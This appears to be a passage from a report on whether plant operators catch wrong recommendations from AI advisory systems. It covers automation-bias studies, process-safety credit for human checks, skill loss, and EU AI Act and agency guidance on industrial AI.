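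The questionnaire score in Abbas and colleagues' paper is also difficult to interpret. The usual formula is understanding minus the difference between the demands of the situation and the attention available. The formula they print is only demand minus available attention, so a lower score could be a good sign. Their combined performance score is no more reliable, because they reported in the preprint that it was higher without the AI and in the published version that it was higher with it. The reaction times are a safer basis for conclusions.

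Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators follow the ordinary procedure when they have time and use AI advice mainly when they don't. That is reasonable for a fault like the loss of nitrogen supply. But participants were under the most pressure in the alarm flood, where the AI gave no clear benefit.

A plant also should not measure reliance by asking people how much they trust the system. One participant ignored the AI, used the on-screen procedures and failed, yet gave the AI a higher trust rating than a participant who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the first participant believed, in hindsight, that the advice would have worked.

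### Whether experts follow wrong advice

Students may behave differently from people doing their own jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed studies of people who made decisions with AI support. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, although their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers, who judged matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave experts tasks outside their normal work. Of the seven studies in which experts did a realistic version of their own job, four found no automation bias and three found only weak evidence of it.

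Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with no stake in a task put less effort into checking. This is plausible, but the tasks in the studies also differed in difficulty. Many of the studies that found the bias involved predictions, which are harder to check than statements about the present. Plant operators are experts with a strong interest in the result, but the recommendations they receive often depend on such predictions.

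Rosbach and colleagues measured how often experts gave up a correct judgement. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time seeing an AI's estimates. The AI was a working model that made substantial errors on about half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a certain genetic test.

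In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had initially been right switched to the AI's wrong answer. The rate at which experts follow wrong advice is higher, because it should count only cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. If there were 120 such cases, for example, the rate would be 38 in 120, or 32%.

Whether the AI helped depends on the measure. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. At the 25% limit, however, experts who changed their answer to agree with the AI corrected 29 judgements but made 38 correct ones wrong. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people's estimates vary from day to day and no group repeated the task without it.

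There were 19 spoiled judgements with the countdown and 19 without it, but their average error was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. The countdown also raised the weight experts gave to the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced people relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), those with over 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five, although only two participants were in the least experienced group.

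The 7% figure doesn't apply to plants. A pathologist can compare the AI's answer with the image, while a board operator often sees only the sensor readings that the software used. Operators also have other equipment to watch, and their decisions change the conditions they face next. But they may soon see a temperature or level respond, which gives them a chance to correct a mistake that a pathologist might never discover. The more general findings probably do apply, namely that experienced people still follow some wrong advice and that time pressure gives the advice more influence. Measuring how often a plant's operators follow wrong advice requires a test with those operators.

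### Whether the combination beats its parts

The usual baseline for such studies is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision.

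People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, perhaps because such people can tell when to overrule it. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was the better of the two, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

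The later experiments with students and pathologists are consistent with the first of these findings, since both groups generally did better with advice than without it. Neither experiment tested the AI alone, so they cannot show whether the person added anything to its accuracy. A plant that will keep its operators in any case can decide whether to introduce the advice by comparing how they perform with and without it. Comparing operators who receive advice with the AI alone shows whether their checks improve the decisions, which matters if the plant wants to count those checks as protection.

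### Design remedies

#### Stated confidence

A display can show how confident the system is, so that operators check doubtful recommendations more carefully. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, participants predicted people's incomes with an AI's help. Seeing the AI's confidence made them rely on it more when it was more likely to be right. But their final decisions did not become more accurate, probably because they had little information that the AI lacked. Operators who have heard an odd noise or know about a repair have more to add. The stated confidence must also be justified, because showing 95% confidence in a wrong recommendation will discourage a useful check. Operators may also use the figure poorly. In the signal-detection experiments, people used an aid inefficiently even though it showed its certainty.

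#### Reasons

Giving people reasons for a recommendation has had mixed results. Ziadeh and Knoche describe studies in which evidence against a recommendation made people consider the recommendation for longer, and others in which the evidence only added work. Information about the whole model, such as its training data and known weaknesses, reduced automation bias in some studies and had no effect in others.

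Ziadeh and Knoche think the type of data explains part of this. People can check a claim about a text or an image by looking at it, so they gain little from an explanation of how the model works. A prediction calculated from many measurements is harder to check, and most plant recommendations are of this type. Operators may therefore find "the model has no data from winter" more useful than a list of the five readings that influenced today's advice. This conclusion is tentative because many of the studies used online workers. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average effect from either explanations or stated confidence.

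Letting users adjust the model is not a sure remedy either. Ziadeh and Knoche describe a "customisation bias", in which people trust the output too much because they think it reflects their own knowledge. An operator who chose a forecast's inputs might therefore check it less carefully.

#### The operator's own judgement first

Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. When they form a view first and then use the AI to test it, their reliance tends to be more appropriate and their decisions more accurate. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested measures such as asking people to decide before seeing the AI's answer or making them wait for it. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least.

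This remedy suits decisions that can wait, such as a daily set-point change. The operator enters an intended value, sees the recommendation and then makes the final choice. The intended, recommended and final values are also enough to calculate the weight of advice. The remedy does not suit a warning that leaves five minutes to act, or an alarm flood, when every extra entry takes time the operator needs to run the plant.

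#### Displays of the physical process

Another approach is to show operators the physical relationships they need to judge the advice themselves. For a drum, the screen could compare how much liquid has flowed in and out. If 40 tonnes have entered and 10 have left, a level reading of zero must be wrong, and so is any recommendation based on it.

Kim Vicente and colleagues tested this idea in the 1990s with a simulated water-heating process. People whose display included mass and energy flows and balances diagnosed faults better than people who saw only the state of the equipment. These experiments did not include AI advice, so they don't show whether such displays help people reject a bad recommendation. The display must use measurements that the recommendation does not depend on, or it may repeat the recommendation's error.

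#### Practice with wrong advice

The plant can also show operators in training what the system's mistakes look like. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process. Participants generally looked at too little information to verify its diagnoses, and when the aid was eventually wrong, the people who followed it tended to have checked least. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. The experiment is closer to plant work than most of the later studies, and it is easy to copy on a training simulator.

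### Why one session can mislead

Each participant in the formaldehyde experiment used the AI for less than an hour. Reliance can change a great deal with longer use. It may grow as the advice keeps being correct, or fall after an early mistake or too many false alarms. People may also gradually learn when the system is reliable.

Operators cannot easily learn about rare errors. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong, an operator has about a 61% chance of seeing 100 correct ones in a row. The operator may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time, and then miss an error when one occurs.

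Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such assistance dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They divide the effect of advice into parts that a trial can estimate. Suppose, in an invented example, that crews keep a product within specification for the following shares of their shifts:

| Crew's experience with the advice | Advice today? | Within specification |
|---|---|---|
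| Never had it | No | 90% |
| Never had it | Yes | 94% |
| Three months | Yes | 91% |
| Three months | No | 88% |

The immediate effect, measurable in a single session, is 94 − 90 = +4 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change that comes with use, 91 − 94 = −3. These add up to the global effect of using the advice all the time, 91 − 90 = +1, so the plant would get only a quarter of the benefit measured in the first session. The last row gives what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, 88 − 90 = −2, which shows whether crews now do worse when the advice is unavailable.

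Operators' memory of the advice can bias a trial that switches it on and off, so Wang and Baiocchi propose a different design. Some operators always have the advice, some never do, and others start or stop receiving it at different times. Comparing a crew that has just started receiving the advice with one that has had it for months separates the immediate effect from habituation.

A single plant may have only four or five crews, too few for all these groups. The plant could combine results with other sites or repeat a simulator exercise after one week, three months and a year. Each exercise would need different faults of similar difficulty, because otherwise the operators would remember the answers. Wang and Baiocchi's method also assumes that the software stays the same throughout the trial. If developers retrain the model every month, a change in reliance may be a sensible response to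 a better or worse model.

### What acceptance rates at plants show

Field data are useful because the operators are experienced and the consequences are real. At the Hiroshima sewage plant, operators applied 97% of the recommendations, but most of these matched their own judgement, so the figure is a poor measure of how much they relied on the AI. They applied 68% of the 304 recommendations that differed from their judgement.

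That figure could mean that the operators were open to reasonable alternatives, or that they deferred too easily. Distinguishing between the two requires knowing which of the 304 recommendations were right. The same problem affects the figures for alerts that operators acted on at Port Arthur and for control models that operators overrode at the car-parts factory.

Plants can learn more by recording what operators do before they accept a recommendation. Amazu and colleagues used simulator logs to measure the time to the first action and to count the screens and procedures each participant opened. They wanted measures that a real control system could record without eye trackers or other equipment that operators might find intrusive. For each recommendation, a plant could log the operator's decision, the time it took, and whether the operator opened the display for the relevant equipment. Suppose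 acceptance rises from 80% to 97% over six months while the typical decision time falls from 40 seconds to 4. If the system has not become more accurate, the operators have probably stopped checking its recommendations.

If the system is good, the logs contain few cases of wrong advice. Testers can present more on a training simulator, mixed with correct recommendations and without telling operators which are which. If ten operators each receive three wrong recommendations and follow 12 of the 30, the estimated rate of following wrong advice is 40%. The plausible range is at least 23% to 59%, and it is wider if some operators check much more carefully than others. The test should include both errors that operators could detect from an independent reading and errors that they could not. An operator who follows advice with an undetectable error may have checked it properly, in which case the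 remedy is another sensor rather than more training.

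## Whether an operator's judgement counts as a safeguard

Plants often set easier requirements for an advisory system than for software that controls equipment, because they expect the operator to catch the advisory system's mistakes. The Japanese ministries' table for plant safety does the same. Easier requirements are justified only if operators prevent more bad actions than their checking causes, and a plant can't know whether they do without measuring it.

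### The argument for easier requirements

A wrong recommendation does no harm until an operator follows it, and plant managers already trust the operator who makes that decision. Operators can hear the pumps, phone a colleague and remember last week's repair. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and operators notice 80% of its errors, they follow wrong advice in only 1% of cases. The plant's alarms and interlocks also remain in place. Strict validation requirements may keep useful software out of the control room and leave operators with no help.

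A practitioner interviewed about the energy industry for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) took a similar view, favouring a human in the loop at first and a gradual reduction of that role as confidence in the system grows.

The best point in this argument is that if an operator is safe enough without software, adding its advice seems unlikely to do harm. This assumes that people watch the plant as closely with advice as without it, but in the formaldehyde experiment, participants with AI advice scored lower on live questions about what the plant was doing.

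### What has to go right

Suppose a fuel depot uses software that recommends when the operator should stop pumping petrol into a tank. The tank's level gauge sticks at 60%, so the software recommends pumping for three more hours, but the tank will overflow in one.

To prevent the overflow, the operator has to look at the plant before following the advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews cross-checked less when automation was present, and followed a recommendation they would not have made themselves. If the software fails to give a warning, the operator has no recommendation to prompt a check.

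The operator also needs time to check recommendations. If 60 arrive in a shift and each takes three minutes to check properly, checking takes three hours. A depot that bought the software to save those three hours cannot also use them for checking. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes this point about police forces that use general-purpose AI for analysis. It considers oversight workable for narrower tools, where a person only has to judge whether the output makes sense in a wider context. A recommended pumping time is closer to the output of a narrow tool, and a language model's diagnosis of a fault is closer to general-purpose analysis. Early warnings can also give operators more time. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed assistant for electricity grids that alerts operators in advance when its confidence in an action is low.

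Even with time to check, the operator may not recognise the mistake, because three hours is a normal pumping time. Seeing the software's answer first may make the mistake harder to recognise. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models engineers who review a list of hazards written by AI. In its main example, an engineer working alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the engineer starts from the AI's list, the two together find only 68%, because the engineer spends most of the time verifying what is already there. If the engineer makes a list first and then asks the AI for gaps, they find 90%. By Siddique's formula, starting from the AI's list does no harm only if the AI alone finds at least about 84% (the paper gives 74%, apparently a slip). These results depend on illustrative values that nobody has measured, and reviewing a list of hazards is different from running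 a plant. But they show how a review could leave a team worse off even if every item on the AI's list is correct.

If the software and the level display rely on the same faulty gauge, even a careful operator might see 60% on the display and conclude that the software is right. The UK's Process Safety Leadership Group says in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) that if an error in shared information misled the first person, it can be expected to mislead the checker too, so "the check has no benefit". The depot's operator needs evidence that doesn't come from the gauge, such as a level measured by hand or the volume pumped so far. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the cybersecurity agencies CISA (US) and ASD's ACSC (Australia) and their partners, recommends training staff to check AI output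 against other sensors and their own senses.

Next, the operator has to know a better action. At the depot this is easy, because stopping the pump is simple and safe. In a reactor that is losing its cooling, an operator who rejects the advice may have to choose among several risky options.

Finally, the operator must be free to refuse a recommendation. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that reviewers without enough time, evidence, authority or organisational support may add little control. If the depot demands a written explanation for every refusal and none for an acceptance, it discourages refusals. Even at Yokkaichi, where experienced staff ran the trial, operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI.

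The operator prevents an error only if all six conditions hold for the same recommendation. If each condition holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones hold, the operator prevents only about 53% of the errors.

### How process safety gives credit to people

Process engineers decided how far to rely on operators long before operators had AI advice. In layer-of-protection analysis, they estimate how often an event that could lead to an accident will occur, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. Suppose tank filling at the depot goes wrong once in ten years, the operator fails to respond to the high-level alarm one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of an overflow is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

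For an ordinary alarm, the Leadership Group counts the sensor, the display, the operator and the equipment that stops the flow as one safeguard, and accepts a failure probability no lower than 0.1 for the whole. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to act correctly in a well-designed system. It considers 0.01 the best achievable, and only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If a plant claims that an alarm response reduces risk more than tenfold, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (2020) classifies it as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a formal reliability standard.

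Even the credit for 0.1 comes with conditions, which Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, set out in detail. The three are consultants in process safety. They want operators to have more than five minutes for a response from the control room and more than ten for one out in the plant. The plant must write a troubleshooting guide for each response, train everyone who might be on shift, and keep records of drills. Reviewing AI advice meets these conditions only in part:

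| Condition for crediting a response to an alarm | Does reviewing AI advice meet it? |
|---|---|
| A clear signal tells the operator to act | No, because a wrong recommendation looks like a right one |
| The response does not depend on whatever has failed | Only if the operator has other measurements |
| There is enough time to notice, decide and act | Sometimes |
| The right response is known in advance | Rarely, because the operator has to work out what is wrong with the advice |
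| Drills show that operators respond correctly | Only if the plant tests them with wrong advice |

Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, explains that HSE applies the second and third conditions strictly. HSE would not accept a claim for credit if the operator relied on the control system's own sensor and display or had other demands on their time, and both are true of most board operators who review AI advice.

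The Leadership Group also considered software that helps operators fill tanks, such as programs that track transfers or detect stuck gauges. It concluded that these aids should not count as a protection layer, partly because they typically rely on the same operator who has to stop the transfer. Engineers may credit them only with making that operator more reliable. The Group also warned against unrealistic claims where the operator has come to rely on the aid to decide when to act. This reasoning applies equally well to current AI, although these aids were much simpler.

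Advice can also remove credit that a plant already has for its operator's response. Bridges and colleagues do not count on an operator to correct a situation that the same operator's error started, because the tiredness or confusion behind the error may still be there. If the depot's operator accepts the advice to keep pumping and this starts the overflow, the operator's response to the high-level alarm no longer counts. If such events happen once in ten years, the calculated frequency of an overflow rises from once in 10,000 years to once in 1,000. The Leadership Group would allow some credit for operators recovering from their own errors, but only with a detailed analysis by a specialist.

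The depot can still earn credit for its operator by installing a high-level alarm with its own sensor and a written rule to stop the pump whenever the alarm sounds, whatever the software recommends. If the first person had accepted the bad advice, a second person would need to respond. But the credit would be for responding to the alarm, and would be the same if the depot had no AI. After an overflow caused the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, the change Chambers lists for tank filling is an electromechanical final layer of protection. The British industry did not rely on operators checking more carefully.

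### When checking makes things worse

An operator who checks recommendations will reject some good ones too, and may replace them with something worse. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong. The operator rejects a wrong one with probability d and a right one with probability r, and whatever the operator does instead is bad with probability h. The share of decisions that end in a bad action is

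e(1 − d) + e·d·h + (1 − e)·r·h

Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, operators reject 10% of the right ones, and 20% of their substitute actions are bad. For 1,000 recommendations, the results are:

| | Operator follows everything | Operator rejects 60% of wrong advice | Operator rejects 30% of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Wrong advice replaced by another bad action | 0 | 6 | 3 |
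| Good advice replaced by a bad action | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| All bad actions | 50 | 45 | 57 |

Checking lowers the rate of bad actions from 0.05 to 0.045 in one case and raises it to 0.057 in the other. It helps only if

d > (1 − e)·r·h / [e(1 − h)]

which is 47.5% here. Better software makes the requirement harder to meet. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong and r and h stay the same, following everything leads to 10 bad actions in 1,000. An operator who catches every error still causes about 22, nearly all of them by replacing good advice. Operators would probably reject less good advice as the software improved, but a plant should confirm this.

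By the same formula, the probability of a bad action when the advice is wrong is 1 − d + d·h. For the operator who catches 60% of errors, this is 52%, compared with the 10% that an alarm response has to achieve. With h at 20%, the probability can't fall below 20% even if the operator catches every error. A plant that wants to reach 10% therefore also has to give operators a good alternative, such as a safe state they can always move to.

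The model gives all bad actions equal weight, which can reverse the conclusion. Suppose five of the 50 wrong recommendations would each cost €100,000, and every other bad action costs €1,000. Following every recommendation costs €545,000. An operator who rejects 30% of the wrong advice, including all five expensive errors, causes more bad actions but reduces the cost to €57,000. If the same operator catches only cheap errors, the cost is €552,000. Operators may well be better at noticing gross errors than subtle ones, but the largest numerical errors are not always the most expensive. The depot's stuck gauge, for example, leads to a recommendation that looks ordinary but causes an overflow.

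The model also leaves out problems the software never flags, and it assumes that one bad decision doesn't affect the next. It uses a single value of h, although finding a good alternative is probably harder in the unusual conditions where the software tends to fail. In practice, d and r change together, because a more suspicious operator rejects more advice of both kinds. A plant deciding whether to buy the software needs the rate of bad actions without it, which the formula doesn't include.

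### A novice and an expert

Suppose the depot's experienced operators have retired, and a newcomer supervises a model trained on their decisions. The newcomer can walk to the tank and has plenty of time, but doesn't know which recommendations are odd or what the old operators would have done instead. Suppose also that 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the newcomer rejects 20% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the good ones, and half of the actions they choose instead are bad, there will be about 69 bad actions per 1,000, compared with 50 if they had followed every recommendation.

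Bridges and colleagues' method for estimating how often people fail to respond correctly to an alarm gives a similar result. It multiplies a base error rate of 0.0008 by a factor for practice. For rarely practised responses, this factor is about (250/n)^0.6, where n is the number of times a year that each operator practises the response or uses it for real. With one practice a year and otherwise good conditions, the failure probability is about 0.022. Low experience or poor training multiplies this by ten, to 0.22, which is above the method's limit of 0.1, so the response doesn't count as a safeguard. For a newcomer reviewing advice, 0.22 is probably too low, because the method assumes an alarm and a written response, and operators reviewing advice usually have neither.

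Suppose an operator with 30 years' experience supervises the software from a remote control room and sees only its display. This operator would recognise a bad recommendation if there were any sign of one. But if 70% of the software's errors come from faulty readings that the display repeats, the operator can catch at most 30% of the errors, which was too few to make checking worthwhile in the earlier calculation. Bridges and colleagues multiply the failure probability by 20 for a missing or misleading display, which raises it from 0.022 to 0.44.

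More training would do little for the expert, who needs raw measurements from separate instruments or a colleague at the tank. Another sensor would do little for the newcomer's judgement, but the newcomer could follow a simple rule, such as stopping the pump and calling for help if a hand measurement differs from the gauge by more than five centimetres. Following the rule doesn't require the retired operators' knowledge, but it covers only errors that somebody foresaw.

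### Loss of skill

Experienced operators may also become less able to catch errors over time. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described a concern that the former manual operators monitoring automated systems were "riding on their skills", and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

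The most direct evidence about AI comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. Critics replied that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that other measures, such as growths found per examination, did not fall significantly. The study therefore suggests a risk but does not prove it. The same paper reports that automation in aviation leaves manual skills largely intact but weakens the ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next, which operators need when they review advice.

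Other medical studies, which didn't involve AI, measured how much skill people lose without practice. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, participants kept an estimated 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors. *Low Frequency, High Complexity* reports that emergency doctors' proficiency at a type of heart ultrasound fell by over 30% after six months without practice. Participants in both studies had learned the skill recently, so the results may overstate the loss for a veteran.

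None of these results comes from a process plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause plant staff to lose manual skills, but they give no measurements. The risk is plausible, particularly for diagnosis, but its size in control rooms is unknown. Under the formula from Bridges and colleagues, an operator who handles a situation once a month has an estimated failure probability of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for one who handles it once in four years. Software that takes over routine decisions could move operators from the first group towards the second, unless the plant replaces the lost practice with drills.

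### Situations that no model has met

Defenders of human judgement can reply that people deal with situations that are absent from any training data. An operator who has never seen petrol running down the side of a tank will still understand that something is wrong and stop the pump. Software trained on ordinary transfers might keep recommending three more hours of pumping. This is a good reason to keep people in control rooms and let them stop the software.

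An operator's judgement isn't a good reason to relax the requirements for the software. Bridges and colleagues give no credit for a response that requires diagnosing a new kind of fault. People sometimes do this brilliantly, but an engineer can't reliably estimate how often they will succeed. At Toledo, the crew drained the drum without stopping the flow into it. To reject bad advice, the operator also has to notice that the situation is new, which is difficult if the display looks normal. The best protection against a new situation is often equipment that works without a diagnosis, such as a high-level shutdown with its own sensor. It stops the flow whether the cause is a stuck gauge, bad advice or something nobody has thought of.

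### Testing operators with wrong advice

A fair test has to measure how well the operator and the software perform together. Estimating d in the formula requires giving operators wrong recommendations, estimating r requires giving them right ones, and estimating h requires letting them carry out their alternative and seeing what happens. Wrong advice should be tested in a simulator. The test should score the final state of the plant and include faults that the software fails to report.

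Alarm drills are the nearest existing model for testing an operator's judgement. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies' plants, in which a supervisor typically handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. Every operator responded correctly and in time. This is good evidence that they knew what to do, since 98 independent successes would put the failure rate below about 3% at 95% confidence. But the card told them something was wrong, so the drills did not test whether they would have noticed, which is the hardest part of reviewing advice. Testing that requires mixing unmarked errors in with correct recommendations.

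Testers should take many of the planted errors from mistakes the software made in its shadow test, because invented ones may be too obvious. They should also include errors with severe consequences and sensor faults that affect both the software and the display, and they should report the results for each type separately. Some operators should face the same situations without the software, so that testers can tell whether it helps.

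A short test needs far more errors than operators would meet in normal work, and this makes their checking look more effective than it is. Suppose 40 of 200 recommendations in a test are wrong. Operators reject 24 of the wrong ones and 16 of the right ones, and 8 of their 40 substitute actions are bad. Together with the 16 wrong recommendations they accept, that makes 24 bad actions, compared with 40 if they had followed every recommendation, so checking seems to prevent 40% of them. But if only 1% of recommendations are wrong at the plant, the same behaviour leads to 25 bad actions per 1,000 recommendations, compared with 10 if operators followed them all. Testers should therefore calculate d, r and h from the test and put the plant's own error rate into the formula.

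Operators who see an error in every fifth recommendation will also become more suspicious than they would be at work. Spreading the errors out reduces this effect, for example by inserting one in each long training session over several months. A plant whose advisory system has an "accept" button could also insert harmless-looking errors on the live screen during quiet periods, with software that blocks the change if the operator accepts it. Operators should know that these tests happen, but not when. The blocking software would need thorough testing, and the plant should not insert errors during an emergency.

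To support a failure probability of 0.1, a plant would need about 30 independent planted errors of the relevant type without a bad outcome. The test should include the least experienced operators who will work alone, and the plant should repeat the test regularly because vigilance and skill can change. Regular testing is feasible, since American regulations require nuclear power plant operators to take a test on abnormal procedures every year, according to Bridges and colleagues. If a plant can't run such a test, or its operators don't pass, it should assume that nobody will catch the software's errors. It then has to make the software reliable enough to work without that check, or add protection that doesn't depend on the operator.

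## What laws and official guidance require, and who is responsible

Most plants have general legal duties to prevent accidents, but no explicit duty to test how their operators respond to wrong advice from AI. From December 2027, the EU will start to apply specific rules on accuracy and human oversight to some advisory systems. Much of the other official material on industrial AI is voluntary or unfinished.

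### What makes a requirement binding

A standard binds a company only if a law, a regulator or a contract invokes it. For example, if a refinery's purchase contract says that a shutdown system must comply with IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for process plants, the supplier has to comply. Some laws invoke standards more loosely. American rules on hazardous chemicals require employers to document that their equipment follows generally accepted good engineering practice, and the regulator accepts the American version of IEC 61511 as an example of such practice. A plant that departs from the standard needs another way to show that its equipment is safe.

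Guidance creates no duty of its own. After an accident, however, an inspector or a court may ask why the company ignored it.

Europe's main law on AI is the AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council amended in July through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains which systems the Commission thinks the strictest rules cover. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow the Commission's reading.

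The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469 that describes risks and methods for AI in safety equipment. They are also preparing a series of specifications, TS 22440. Nuclear and aviation regulators have published their own ways of grading AI.

| Document | Binding? | Status in late 2026 |
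|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | In force, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Commission guidelines on high-risk AI | No | Draft from May 2026 |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | If a law, regulator or contract invokes them | Published and in use |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No, it only describes methods | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Only if invoked, once published | Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April |
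| Agencies' guidance on AI in operational technology | No | Published in December 2025 |
| Japanese ministries' plant-safety guidelines | No | Second edition, from 2021, in use |
| US nuclear regulator's levels of AI use | No | Part of a 2023 strategic plan |
| European aviation regulator's levels of AI | No | Concept paper from 2024, proposed specifications from November 2025 |

The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission intends to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026.

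### The agencies' guidance of December 2025

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their guidance with other American agencies and the cybersecurity centres of five more countries. It covers AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. The agencies state that all actions under the guidance are voluntary.

The agencies advise testing AI first on equipment set aside for the purpose, then on more realistic systems that include real control hardware, and only then continuing the tests in production. This order resembles the stages of a good plant trial, but the agencies set no acceptance threshold or minimum number of trials. They tell plants to learn in which states the AI fails, how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the number of false positives compares with the number of real problems.

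Their worked example is weaker. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and will judge it by a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs. The only risk the example lists is replacing equipment too early. It omits missed failures, which could wreck the generator or hurt somebody, and gives no figure for the "reliable" detection it requires.

The agencies distinguish passive AI from AI that directly influences control, where problems can escalate before operators notice them. They want plants to limit AI's direct control without a human in the loop. Recommendations from passive systems can go through the plant's existing change-management process, in which engineers review a proposed change before anyone makes it. This works for a recommendation to replace a bearing next month, but it would be far too slow for the column at Yokkaichi, where operators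 adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes.

The agencies also want plants to decide in advance when poor performance should make them return to systems without AI, and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI if it fails. For an advisory system, the fallback is usually operators working without advice, so the plan depends on whether they can still work that way.

The agencies' firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They reason that such a model can invent a plausible answer and give operators false information. The same reasoning applies to a model that only advises, but the recommendation covers only *making* decisions. It does not cover an operator who asks a chatbot why a reactor is overheating and acts on the answer. The safest reading is that a plant should not let such an answer determine a safety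 action unless the operator can confirm it independently.

### When the AI Act treats advice as high-risk

The AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. An industrial advisory system can enter this class in two ways.

One way is through a regulated product, such as pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres. The system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. The other way is as a safety component of critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Commission's draft also requires that the company using the system be designated a "critical entity" by its government, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Refineries, chemical works and steelworks are not on the infrastructure list, so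 their advisory systems would normally qualify only through a product.

The amended definition of a safety component covers any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers people or property. It excludes software that only assists users or optimises performance in ways unrelated to safety. But the European Parliament and Council added that such software still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety.

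The European Commission illustrates this with household heating. Software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Software that only schedules the heating is not, because a failure would cause discomfort or a higher bill. Similar reasoning would apply to a tool that recommends steam settings for a distillation column. The tool is outside the definition if a bad setting would at worst waste steam, but the vendor would find that harder to argue if a bad setting could flood the column and release flammable vapour.

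The vendor's description of the product also matters. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a disclaimer against high-risk use won't keep a system out of the high-risk class if the vendor's marketing encourages that use. Human involvement doesn't take a system out of that class either if the system's purpose falls within one of the listed areas, such as critical infrastructure.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an official page of examples, shows how fine the line can be for advice. Both of these systems help people run an electricity grid:

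| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage so that an operator can switch loads | No |

The Commission excludes the outage warning because it is one precaution among several, is not essential for safe operation and does not act by itself. The Commission also says that a false warning would not create an outage. This reasoning does not cover outages that the software fails to predict, or operators who switch loads unnecessarily and cause a new problem.

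The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with another example on the same page. The Commission classes AI that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, even though it is an additional safeguard that isn't needed to manage the bridge. A recital in the AI Act likewise describes safety components of infrastructure as not necessary for the infrastructure to function. It therefore seems a poor reason to exclude a warning system that it is optional. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a vendor of such a system would be wise to record the reasons for its classification.

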